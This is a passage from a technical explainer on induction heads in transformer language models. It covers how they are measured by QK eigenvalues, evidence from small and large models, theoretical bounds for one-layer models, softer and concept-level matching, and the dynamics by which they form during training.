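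extends the earlier formula for "cat" to every pair of tokens. Its rows stand for the current token and its columns for the recorded one, so equality matches appear on the diagonal. The entry for 7 and 7 is the unscaled score that position 2 receives in the example.

The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Olsson and colleagues computed M for every earlier head, weighted each matrix by how strongly that head attended to the preceding token, added the matrices and took the trace. In their small models, heads with a high trace tended to have high prefix-matching scores. A similar eigenvalue measure for the OV circuit agreed with the copying score in small attention-only models.

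The trace can be misleading because it ignores the entries off the diagonal. In a vocabulary of three tokens, a matrix with 5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere matches each token only to itself and has a trace of 15. A matrix with 5 in every cell has the same trace and no negative eigenvalues, but it gives every position the same score. The trace is therefore stronger evidence of matching when the same head also matches prefixes on random text, which it couldn't do with a matrix of equal entries.

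### The evidence in small and large models

Elhage and colleagues analysed the circuit in a two-layer model without MLP layers. One head in the first layer attended mainly to the preceding token, and several heads in the second layer read its output through their keys. These second-layer heads could continue random sequences repeated three times. In all of them, both the matching product and the OV circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues. The researchers had selected these heads because they composed strongly with the previous-token head. Strong composition could also have produced negative eigenvalues, so the result did test the proposed mechanism.

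Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in this model because of a software bug. They meant to measure how strongly two heads compose by the size of a product of four weight matrices. Their software moved one matrix from the front of the product to the back, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can change the size. The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the expected match with the previous-token head and to filter out other kinds of composition. In the corrected results, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah maintained that the error didn't reflect the team's general understanding of induction heads, since they had chosen this model because it seemed unusually simple. The two-head circuit is part of how the model works,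 but the original paper made it look more complete than it was.

In an independent replication, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found the same two kinds of head in other two-layer attention-only models and tested how much of their effect the simple account explains. He replaced their attention scores with idealised ones and compared the resulting prediction error with the error after removing the head altogether, as he describes in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. These rules don't explain the remaining quarter.

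Olsson and colleagues extended the study to 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Every model with more than one layer developed heads with high prefix-matching scores, and these heads also tended to have high copying scores. These heads were in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models. In a separate replication, Tom Lieberum found heads with the same behaviour in GPT2-XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B. The behavioural scores can't be used to identify which earlier heads make this behaviour possible.

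The causal evidence comes from small models, in which Olsson and colleagues ablated each head in turn. They found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning in attention-only models. In small models with MLP layers, they considered the same result only suggestive that these heads are the main cause. They didn't run ablations on the full-scale models, where the evidence for a major role was largely a correlation during training. The heads appeared abruptly at the same time as in-context learning improved.

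Even the small-model ablations test only part of the circuit. The main version removed a head's output but kept the attention patterns of all later heads fixed. When the previous-token head is removed this way, the induction head still attends to the right position, because its pattern comes from the intact model. The method can therefore show that an induction head carries useful information, but not that it needs the previous-token head to find that information.

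### Why a single layer has to be very large

A head in a one-layer model can't match a token with the record of a preceding token, but this alone doesn't rule out the model producing the right output in some other way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that doing so would require a very large model. In their version of the task, the model must output, for every token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a special symbol if there was none.

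The proof uses a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of k bits, f₁ to fₖ, and Bob has a number i* between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at position i*. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message has to distinguish all 2ᵏ possible strings, which takes at least k bits.

Sanford and colleagues turn this into an induction task by placing a marker before each of Alice's bits and a question mark at the end:

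e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₖ fₖ ?

The marker before the bit Bob needs is also a question mark, and all the other markers are 0. For instance, if Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob needs the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The earlier question mark comes just before the bit Bob needs, so a model that solves the induction task outputs that bit, 0.

Alice and Bob can now simulate a one-layer transformer together. At the final question mark, each head computes the usual softmax average:

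Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In the first layer, the score sⱼ and the value vector vⱼ depend only on position j and the token there. Alice can therefore compute the terms for her bits without knowing Bob's markers. For each head, she sends him the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the terms for his markers and the final question mark, then computes the model's output.

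Suppose the model has h heads, an embedding dimension of m and numbers with p bits of precision. Alice's message then takes at most C·h·m·p bits for some constant C. It must contain at least k bits, and the sequence has length n = 2k + 1, so

hmp ≥ (n − 1) / (2C)

In the usual notation this is hmp = Ω(n), meaning the model's size must grow at least in proportion to the input's length.

The simulation fails with two layers because a previous-token head in the first layer would copy Bob's markers into the vectors at Alice's positions, which is the same step that makes the induction circuit possible. The keys for her bits would then depend on his markers, so she could no longer compute the bits' total contribution alone.

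A large enough one-layer model can solve the task by storing the whole sequence in its final vector. One head attends equally to all positions and writes each token into its own coordinate, and the output function then searches the vector for the answer. For a small alphabet, this needs about one dimension per position. Sanford and colleagues put no limit on how complicated the output function may be, so their lower bound holds even with unlimited computation after the attention layer.

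The bound describes how size must grow and is weak for models of ordinary size. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and room for 8,192 tokens. With 16 bits per number, hmp is about 147,000, far above the theorem's minimum. The theorem uses only three symbols. A version for these models' vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would set a higher minimum, since each of Alice's symbols could then carry up to 16 bits. But the current theorem doesn't explain why the one-layer models failed to learn induction. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who found that two-layer transformers could learn a version of the task but one-layer transformers were difficult to train on it. Training may therefore fail even when a one-layer model is well above the minimum size.

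### Small constructions that solve the task

By contrast, two layers with one head each are enough. Sanford and colleagues cite constructions for texts of n tokens in which the number of heads and the embedding dimension stay constant and the precision grows only as log n, if the alphabet has at most n symbols. The required size is exponentially smaller than for one layer. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, whereas the one-layer bound grows in proportion to n.

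A constant number of dimensions can distinguish up to n tokens if, for example, the tokens are spaced evenly around a unit circle. The dot product of a token with itself is then 1, and for 1,000 tokens the dot product with its nearest neighbour is lower by about 0.00002. A head would have to multiply its scores by roughly 460,000 to reach the margin of 9.1 calculated earlier for 1,000 positions. Such a head needs few dimensions but very precise numbers, whereas trained heads have dozens of dimensions and fairly coarse numbers. The construction is therefore evidence about what two layers can express, not about how trained models represent tokens.

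If there are several matches, the task also requires choosing the most recent. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, breaks ties by adding a tiny positional term such as −1/(j + 1) to the score at position j, so that later positions score slightly higher. The difference between positions 1,000 and 1,001 is about one millionth, so a softmax head again has to multiply its scores by a large factor to put nearly all its attention on the later match.

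Yang and colleagues' induction example uses a different rule. It counts how often each token has followed the current one and returns the most frequent, choosing the alphabetically first in a tie. After A C A C A B A, this rule gives C, whereas Sanford and colleagues' rule gives B.

Trained induction heads don't all follow the same rule. In *Not induction heads created equal*, Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. In layer 15, one induction head attended most to the most recent repetition and another to the first. A third attended about equally to all of them. This is close to counting, because a token that has followed more often receives a larger share of the attention. A fourth did much the same but also attended to the tokens around the expected one.

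The constructions so far assume that the previous-token head can identify the position just before the current one. The model doesn't need to be given position vectors for this. If it can only attend backwards, it can compute each position from the number of tokens available there. Suppose a head in the first layer attends equally to every available position, and its value is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. At position i, counting the start token as position 1, its output is 1/i. A feed-forward layer can turn this number into a position vector for a previous-token head in the second layer, and an induction head can follow in the third. This construction needs one more attention layer and, in long texts, high precision, since 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 differ by only about one millionth.

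## Matching longer, softer and more abstract contexts

The basic induction circuit compares the current token with a record of one preceding token. In ordinary text, a match on one token is often weak evidence of what comes next. A word like "the" may have hundreds of earlier copies, each followed by a different word. A text may also return to a subject in new words, and then no token matches. Trained models have heads that compare several tokens, and others that compare features such as sound or meaning. Attention can also give a partial match part of the weight.

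### Longer prefixes

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small need different amounts of matching text. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the expected next token even when only one token before it matched. Head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 in that case, but more than 0.7 when two or more tokens matched.

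The difference also appeared in real text of the form A B C … A B. When the researchers replaced the second A with a random token, leaving only B to match, head 5.1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. In a small two-layer model, however, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier found long-prefix matching in both induction heads.

The token before an earlier copy also matters in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues left open what the circuit's position signal encodes. Kissane and colleagues found that it depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the "and" in "John and Mary", not on the distance between the name's two mentions. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 with outputs from sentences that had other names and filler text that changed the distances, but kept the repeated name on the same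 side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against removing these outputs. When the replacement outputs came from a sentence that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%.

To match two tokens, a head needs a key at C that records A and B in order, and a query at the final B that contains B and the A before it. The obvious design uses a separate copying head for each preceding token, so matching k tokens takes k heads in the first layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that, for any fixed k, a model with two attention layers of one head each and an MLP between them can find earlier occurrences of the last k tokens and predict from what followed. Earlier designs needed either more heads or a third attention layer.

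The single head records several tokens by giving each a different share of its attention. The token i places back gets a share proportional to 3ⁱ. For k = 2, the shares are 1/4 for the preceding token and 3/4 for the one before it, so the record at C is

v = ¼ e(B) + ¾ e(A)

Each token has its own coordinate in this construction, so B A would leave a different record from A B.

The query is harder to build because it has to include the current token. Suppose the text ends in Z A B. At B, the head has recorded ¼ e(A) + ¾ e(Z), but the query should be ¼ e(B) + ¾ e(A). The MLP corrects this by subtracting ¾ e(Z), multiplying the rest by three and adding ¼ e(B). It can identify Z because the oldest token always has more than two-thirds of the total weight. The second attention layer then compares the corrected vector with the record at each position by the cosine of the angle between them, which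 is 1 only when all k tokens match in order.

The cosine for a near miss can be very close to 1. If only the most recent token is wrong, and the wrong token occurs nowhere else in the context, the cosine is 0.9 for k = 2 and 0.989 for k = 3. For k = 10 it is about two billionths below 1. The construction therefore needs more numerical precision as k grows, and the proof mainly shows what two layers can express. Still, when the researchers trained a model with one head per layer on sequences that required k = 3, its first-layer attention rose steadily over the three preceding positions and dropped to zero beyond them, as in the construction. Their proof that training finds the circuit covers only k = 1, with most of the model's parameters fixed at suitable values.

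### Partial matches and n-gram smoothing

The longer the required match, the fewer earlier places satisfy it. N-gram models, the standard language models before neural networks, had the same problem. An n-gram model counts which tokens have followed the last few tokens and turns the counts into probabilities. If those tokens have never occurred together, it has nothing to count. Smoothing methods address this by using counts from shorter contexts. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the estimates from contexts of every length in fixed proportions, while Katz back-off uses the longest context that has occurred.

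D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that an induction circuit does something similar when its softmax doesn't put all the weight on the best match. In their circuit, k first-layer heads copy the k preceding tokens into separate parts of the residual stream. A second-layer head compares these with the last k tokens of the text, place by place, and each agreement adds β to the score. If oⱼ is the number of agreements at position j, the predicted probability of a token m is

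P(m) = Σ_{j: xⱼ = m} exp(β oⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(β oⱼ)

The upper sum includes only the positions that hold m, and the lower sum includes every position with k tokens before it.

In the text A B C D B E A B, with k = 2 and β = 2, the model has to predict the token that follows the final A B.

| Position | Token | Two tokens before it | Agreements | exp(2o) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A B | 2 | 54.6 | 82.7% |
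| 4 | D | B C | 0 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | B | C D | 0 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 6 | E | D B | 1 | 7.4 | 11.2% |
| 7 | A | B E | 0 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 8 | B | E A | 0 | 1 | 1.5% |

The circuit gives C the highest probability because C followed the exact pair, but it gives E some probability because E followed another B. With β = 5, C would get 99.3%, and as β goes to infinity, the circuit counts only exact matches. With β = 0, the context has no effect, and the circuit predicts each token in proportion to how often it occurred.

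If the text ends in F B instead of A B, the pair is new, so the best available matches are the two earlier places that follow a B. C and E then get 39% each. The circuit falls back on a shorter context even though it has no rule for doing so.

Writing γ for exp(β) − 1 makes the connection to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing exact. An exact match of two tokens has the weight exp(2β) = (1 + γ)² = 1 + 2γ + γ², so it counts once in an estimate that ignores the context, once in each of two single-token estimates, and once in the estimate for the pair. Over the whole example, the estimate that ignores the context gets 9% of the weight, the two single-token estimates together get 29%, and the pair estimate gets 62%. When the text ends in F B, the pair has no matches, so the first estimate gets 32% and the single-token estimates get 68%. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing sets these shares in advance, but here they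 depend on the matches in the text. The circuit also counts agreement on the older token alone, which the classical methods ignore.

A start token can provide another kind of smoothing. The letter F doesn't occur in the original example, so its probability is zero. If the start token represents all six letters equally and has a weight of 32.8, F rises to 5.5% and C falls to 61%. For large β, this is the same as adding a constant to every count. This requires the start token's value vector to represent the whole vocabulary, unlike the near-zero vectors that Elhage and colleagues observed.

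D'Angelo and colleagues tested the account on two-layer transformers, using sequences of five symbols in which the next symbol depended on the last two. When they chose the continuations of each pair of symbols independently, models without a start token spread their attention over partial matches, while models with a start token used it to add constant counts. When pairs with the same most recent symbol had related continuations, the models used partial matches even with a start token. A hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers, one β for each place, then predicted as well as the fully trained models.

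In the related-continuation setting, the models gave more weight to agreement on the most recent symbol than on the older one. The single-head construction with powers of three gives more weight to the older symbol, because it uses unequal shares to record the order of the tokens. This weighting doesn't affect a head that accepts only exact matches, but it would rank partial matches badly in text where recent words matter most.

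These models were very small, and the construction uses attention weights directly as probabilities, whereas a language model's heads add to logits. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence from a larger model, reporting the same exponential weighting in a seven-billion-parameter model reading prose. The researchers removed no heads, so the result shows where heads attend but not whether the model depends on that attention. The classic induction pattern also accounted for less than 2% of the attention they measured.

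### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Counting agreements still treats any two tokens as either equal or different. To find out whether a head compares something more general, researchers can split its attention score into features. The QK attribution method of Kamath and colleagues first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If the features at the current position i have directions dₐ and strengths fₐ, and those at the earlier position j have directions d_b and strengths g_b, then

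s(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (dₐᵀ W_QK d_b) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

The expression in brackets depends only on the weights and corresponds to one cell in Elhage and colleagues' table of token pairs, with features in place of tokens. Sorting the products by size shows which pairs of features raised or lowered the score.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku must predict "Sally" after a second "Aunt". On the standard account, a previous-token head at the first "Sally" attends to "Aunt" based on its position. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible also attend based on the words themselves. Their attention scores came mostly from features for a first name in the query and features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", in the key. Position presumably matters too, especially in a text with several titles, but the researchers did not analyze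 it.

At the second "Aunt", later heads match the category of aunts' and uncles' names. In the longer "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, they match both this category and the word "Mary". If a head added these two signals in both the query and the key, then multiplied the two sums, the product would include cross terms, such as "Mary" in the query times the category in the key. These cross terms were weak, so the heads must make at least two separate comparisons and add the results.

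A large query-key product can also reflect a general preference for certain tokens. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates this from matching by splitting both the query and the key into an average and a deviation from it. The average query multiplied by a particular key shows what attracts attention regardless of the current token. A match can appear only in the product of the two deviations. In the paper's example, one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other.

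All such results depend on the dictionary of features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits the query and key matrices into simpler parts, so the QK circuit becomes a sum over pairs of parts. Neither approach alone shows which position receives the most attention after the softmax. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) simulates this step by applying a softmax across all the features in the dictionary, although any real text contains only some of them.

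### Matching a sound, copying a meaning

The clearest example of a match between different tokens comes from poetry. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting attention heads on a wide range of text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" had not occurred before, so repetition could not explain this. QK attribution paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

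The copying was entirely literal, since the OV circuit read a line break at the attended position and raised the logit of another line break. The head thus uses the rhyme to predict that the line will end, just as an ordinary induction head uses a repeated word to predict the word that followed it earlier.

Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match opposites, match "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. Literal copying was common among induction heads in early layers, while looser matching was common in the middle layers. A score that counts attention only after repeated tokens will miss much of this looser matching.

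Some heads copy a meaning even when the text they match is an exact repeat. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). Their prompt contained random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens followed by "w". They took each head's output from the position just before the second "w" and put it into a prompt without the earlier "waxwing". For some heads, this made "ax" more likely after "w". These heads' output came from before the word began, so it probably carried the whole word and not only its first token.

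Feucht and colleagues call these concept induction heads. They also ranked heads by how much they helped to copy the next token in a random sequence, and found little overlap with the ranking for concept induction. When they replaced the word with a string of random tokens, the effects were at most a third as large, which suggests that the concept heads carry meaningful units and not just several tokens at once. The two groups also attend to different tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane", where the model has read the whole word. A few heads show some of both behaviors.

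Ablations in Llama-2-7b showed that concept heads and token heads do different jobs. The model saw a list of ten words and had to produce a second list. Removing concept heads reduced accuracy when the second list contained translations, synonyms or antonyms, but had no effect on literal copying. Removing token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy random tokens but left translation intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since it can copy them by token or by meaning. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The separation between the two groups was also weaker for single-token words.

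With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word. After a similar ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension.

Feucht and colleagues then tested whether the copied content belongs to a particular language. They took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and put them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the first prompt's word in Chinese. Swapping the outputs of function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, instead changed the language of the answer but kept the word. The two sets overlap, since the top concept head in both Llama models was also the top function-vector head.

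The heads' weights support this account. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) passed word vectors through the weights of the concept heads, then added and subtracted them to solve analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The correct word was nearest to the result 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The token heads' weights worked for relations between word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

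Because the "waxwing" prompts repeat text exactly, the concept heads could have found the right place by a literal comparison. Translating between lists requires something else, perhaps matching positions in the two lists. The experiments show where concept heads attend and what information they carry, but not what they compare.

### Heads that respond to a mismatch

A head can also attend to the item that does not belong. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "Europe" to "Zambia" when Zambia is the only non-European country in a list. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one city was in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

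To see how the head does this, Luger and colleagues compared its query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting each group's average. The average cosine was −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, the cosine between a country and its own cities was +0.17. The head's query and key matrices therefore turn a weak similarity into a strong dissimilarity, which the researchers call same-set suppression.

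The head could pick out the foreign city by giving lower scores to the cities that belong, without a signal that marks any city as foreign. If the four cities that belong scored −3 and the foreign one scored 0, the softmax would give the foreign city 83% of the attention among the five. A general preference for places would keep ordinary words from gaining attention too. That preference is plausible because the tokens this head attends to most are mostly places.

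The pattern is much less consistent in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as suppression would predict. But replacing it with 51 other African countries gave a median weight of only 0.27, so being a different country doesn't fully explain the original attention. Some of the head's other examples don't involve places.

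Heads that check whether a statement is correct use both matches and mismatches. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads, concordance heads and discordance heads, that attend from the colour to "banana". Features for "yellow" and "banana" raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while "red" has the opposite effects. Concordance heads then write a feature for plausible properties, and discordance heads write one for statements that don't fit. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

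The researchers tested this by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, while the text still read "yellow". The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" took a larger intervention than the reverse, possibly because the model answers "Yes" only if several checks all succeed.

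The same heads help check sums. For "18 + 5 = 23", features at "23" for numbers five apart interact with the features of the "5". Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses the effects. Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum. The eigenvalues of the QK circuit tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, which agrees with the feature analysis and does not rely on a dictionary. The researchers have not established how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

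### What remains of equality

The rhyme match still fits the definition of an equality match, because the query and the key carry the same vowel sound. "Dream" and "gleam" are different tokens, but the head compares only their vowel sounds. A match between the names of an aunt and an uncle works similarly.

Partial overlap between contexts differs from equality because it isn't transitive. A B shares a token with D B, and D B shares one with D C, but A B and D C have no token in common. The circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues still compares single tokens exactly, but it adds up the results into a degree of similarity. The relation between "banana" and "yellow" is further from equality. The model may have attached a yellow feature to "banana" in an earlier layer, which would make the comparison an ordinary match. Or the QK circuit may have learned which colours go with which objects, in which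 case the head tests whether the two are compatible.

The softmax also makes each match's attention weight depend on the other matches in the text. In the n-gram example, E followed a B that came after the wrong token. E got 11% of the attention when an exact match was available and 39% when there was none, though its score was the same both times. A high attention weight therefore identifies the best match in the text, which may be a poor one.

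### Heads with several functions

Names such as "concordance head" come from the prompts researchers used to study the heads, but few heads seem to do only one thing. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely linked to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% have more than one function. The count relies on human judgement and a small sample of features, but the researchers confirmed one case by ablation. Head 10.2 mattered more than any other head in its layer both for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses.

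Luger and colleagues found three functions in a head that earlier work had linked to measuring line width. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, between the pieces of a long word, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. Its query, key and output vectors form separate clusters for these three cases. The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, but the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

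Another head seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but it also attends to relevant content in dialogues and when the model classifies the sentiment of a text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key matrix maps several of them to similar vectors, including the one for "correct answer". Luger and colleagues think this head may have a single function, which is to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They don't yet have a description precise enough to test on every example.

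## How matching circuits form during training

A model starts training with random weights, so it has neither a previous-token head nor an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that induction heads appear abruptly early in training and that in-context learning improves at the same time.

Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. They subtracted the average loss at the 500th token of a text from that at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 before about 2.5 billion tokens of training and about 0.4 after 5 billion. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th token as at the 50th. The difference then stayed about the same for the rest of training, in both small and large models. Prefix-matching scores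 rose during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

### What the timing proves

The model's predictions changed as induction heads would change them. Olsson and colleagues compared its predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier copies of "Mrs". A general improvement in language modelling would not explain that new error. The window also didn't coincide with any scheduled change to the learning rate or other training settings.

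The timing alone can't show that induction heads cause most in-context learning. Other circuits that need two layers could form in the same window and contribute to in-context learning. Except for a few small models that used a different dataset, all the models were also trained on the same tokens in the same order, so their agreement on the timing is weaker evidence. And a constant score after the window doesn't mean the mechanism stays the same. The smeared-key experiment is stronger evidence because it changed when the heads could form, and the timing of in-context learning shifted too. But the effect was largest in small models.

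The onset does not come at a fixed number of tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on web text with different batch sizes and context lengths. If B is the number of sequences per update and C the number of tokens per sequence, the heads begin to form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

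updates. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, this gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but nearly nine times as many tokens, 407 million instead of 46 million. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the observed count is the number of updates multiplied by batch size B and context size C, so both counts tend to rise with B and C.

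Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many training sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping B and C fixed. More repetition made the matching score rise faster but didn't significantly change when it began to rise. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair, or when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter.

### Why the onset is abrupt

Each part of the induction circuit is of little use without the others. It doesn't help to record the preceding token if no later head reads that record, or to find the right position if the head can't copy the token there. Slightly improving one part therefore hardly reduces the loss until the other parts work.

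Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with three vectors that have to reach the right product. In the simplest case, each vector is a single number and the product should be 1:

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at the rate (1 − abc)bc, which is tiny while b and c are small. Suppose a, b and c all start at 0.1. The table shows what happens if we clamp some of them, holding them at their correct value of 1 from the start.

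| Clamped | Product at the start | Time until it reaches 0.5 | Further time until 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.01 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| b and c | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

With none of the numbers clamped, the product is only 0.008 after 5 units of time, but it later rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in less than one unit. With two numbers clamped, the third approaches its target smoothly, without a plateau. An abrupt change in the whole system can therefore come from parts that would each learn gradually on their own.

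Singh and colleagues used the same idea to analyze the parts of a real induction circuit. They trained two-layer attention-only models on a toy task made from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters, whose label the model has to predict. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to find the earlier copy of the character and copy the label that followed it. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time because the model was choosing between the two labels in the sequence. It then rose quickly to 99.99%.

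The researchers trained a version of the model with a single second-layer head. During training, they replaced the activations of some steps in the circuit with the values a perfect circuit would produce, while the rest of the model learned as usual.

| Steps clamped | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| none | a plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 updates |
| where the previous-token head attends | nearly the same |
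| the whole previous-token head | a sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 updates |
| copying | a short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 updates |
| everything except copying | a smooth fall |
| everything except the induction head's matching | a nearly smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts must work together: the previous-token head, the induction head's match, and copying. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. The experiment also shows that a head's attention pattern is an incomplete measure of progress. Giving the model a perfect previous-token attention pattern barely changed how learning proceeded, because the head still had to learn to write information that the next layer could use.

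The three parts also explain why changes to the data delay the circuit. When the data had more kinds of character, the model took longer to learn the match but not to learn copying. More labels delayed copying but not the match. The two delays look the same in the overall loss curve. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this.

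The full model had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 1%, and the strongest alone could reach 98% accuracy. When the researchers trained the model with only one of these heads, it still learned the task, but later. The extra heads seem to have helped the circuit form sooner, although they weren't necessary for the final circuit.

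### Which weights learn first

Clamping shows that the parts depend on one another, but not which one normally forms first. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied the order using artificial text. Each sequence was 256 characters long, and most characters were drawn according to how often character pairs occur in Shakespeare's text. Within a sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by the same character, which was chosen anew for every sequence. A model can learn the ordinary pair frequencies during training, but it has to find the trigger pairs in the sequence it is reading.

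The researchers treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors. To make an input vector uᵢ retrieve an output vector vⱼ, one adds the product vⱼ uᵢᵀ to the matrix:

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

If the vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular, vⱼᵀ W uᵢ is close to αᵢⱼ, the strength of that pair. An induction circuit needs three such memories. Here e(k) is the embedding of token k, u(k) is its unembedding vector, p(t) is the vector for position t, W_V is the induction head's value matrix and W′_OV is the OV circuit of the previous-token head:

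- The first layer's QK circuit, Σₜ p(t) p(t − 1)ᵀ, pairs each position with the one before it.
- The second layer's QK circuit, Σₖ e(k) (W′_OV e(k))ᵀ, pairs each token with the record that the previous-token head makes of it.
- The second layer's output matrix, Σₖ u(k) (W_V e(k))ᵀ, pairs the value of each attended token with that token's logit.

The second memory performs the equality test. Inserting it into the earlier formula for "cat" gives a score near 1 when the current and recorded tokens are both "cat", and near 0 when they differ.

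To make the three memories easy to identify, Bietti and colleagues fixed the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. They then froze different layers for the first 300 updates. The output matrix learned to copy even while attention was still spread evenly, but the QK circuits learned nothing until the output matrix had begun to work. The second layer's QK circuit was also easier to learn without the first layer's than the first layer's was without the second's. Learning therefore tends to go backwards through the circuit, from copying to matching to recording the preceding token, although the two QK circuits learned best together.

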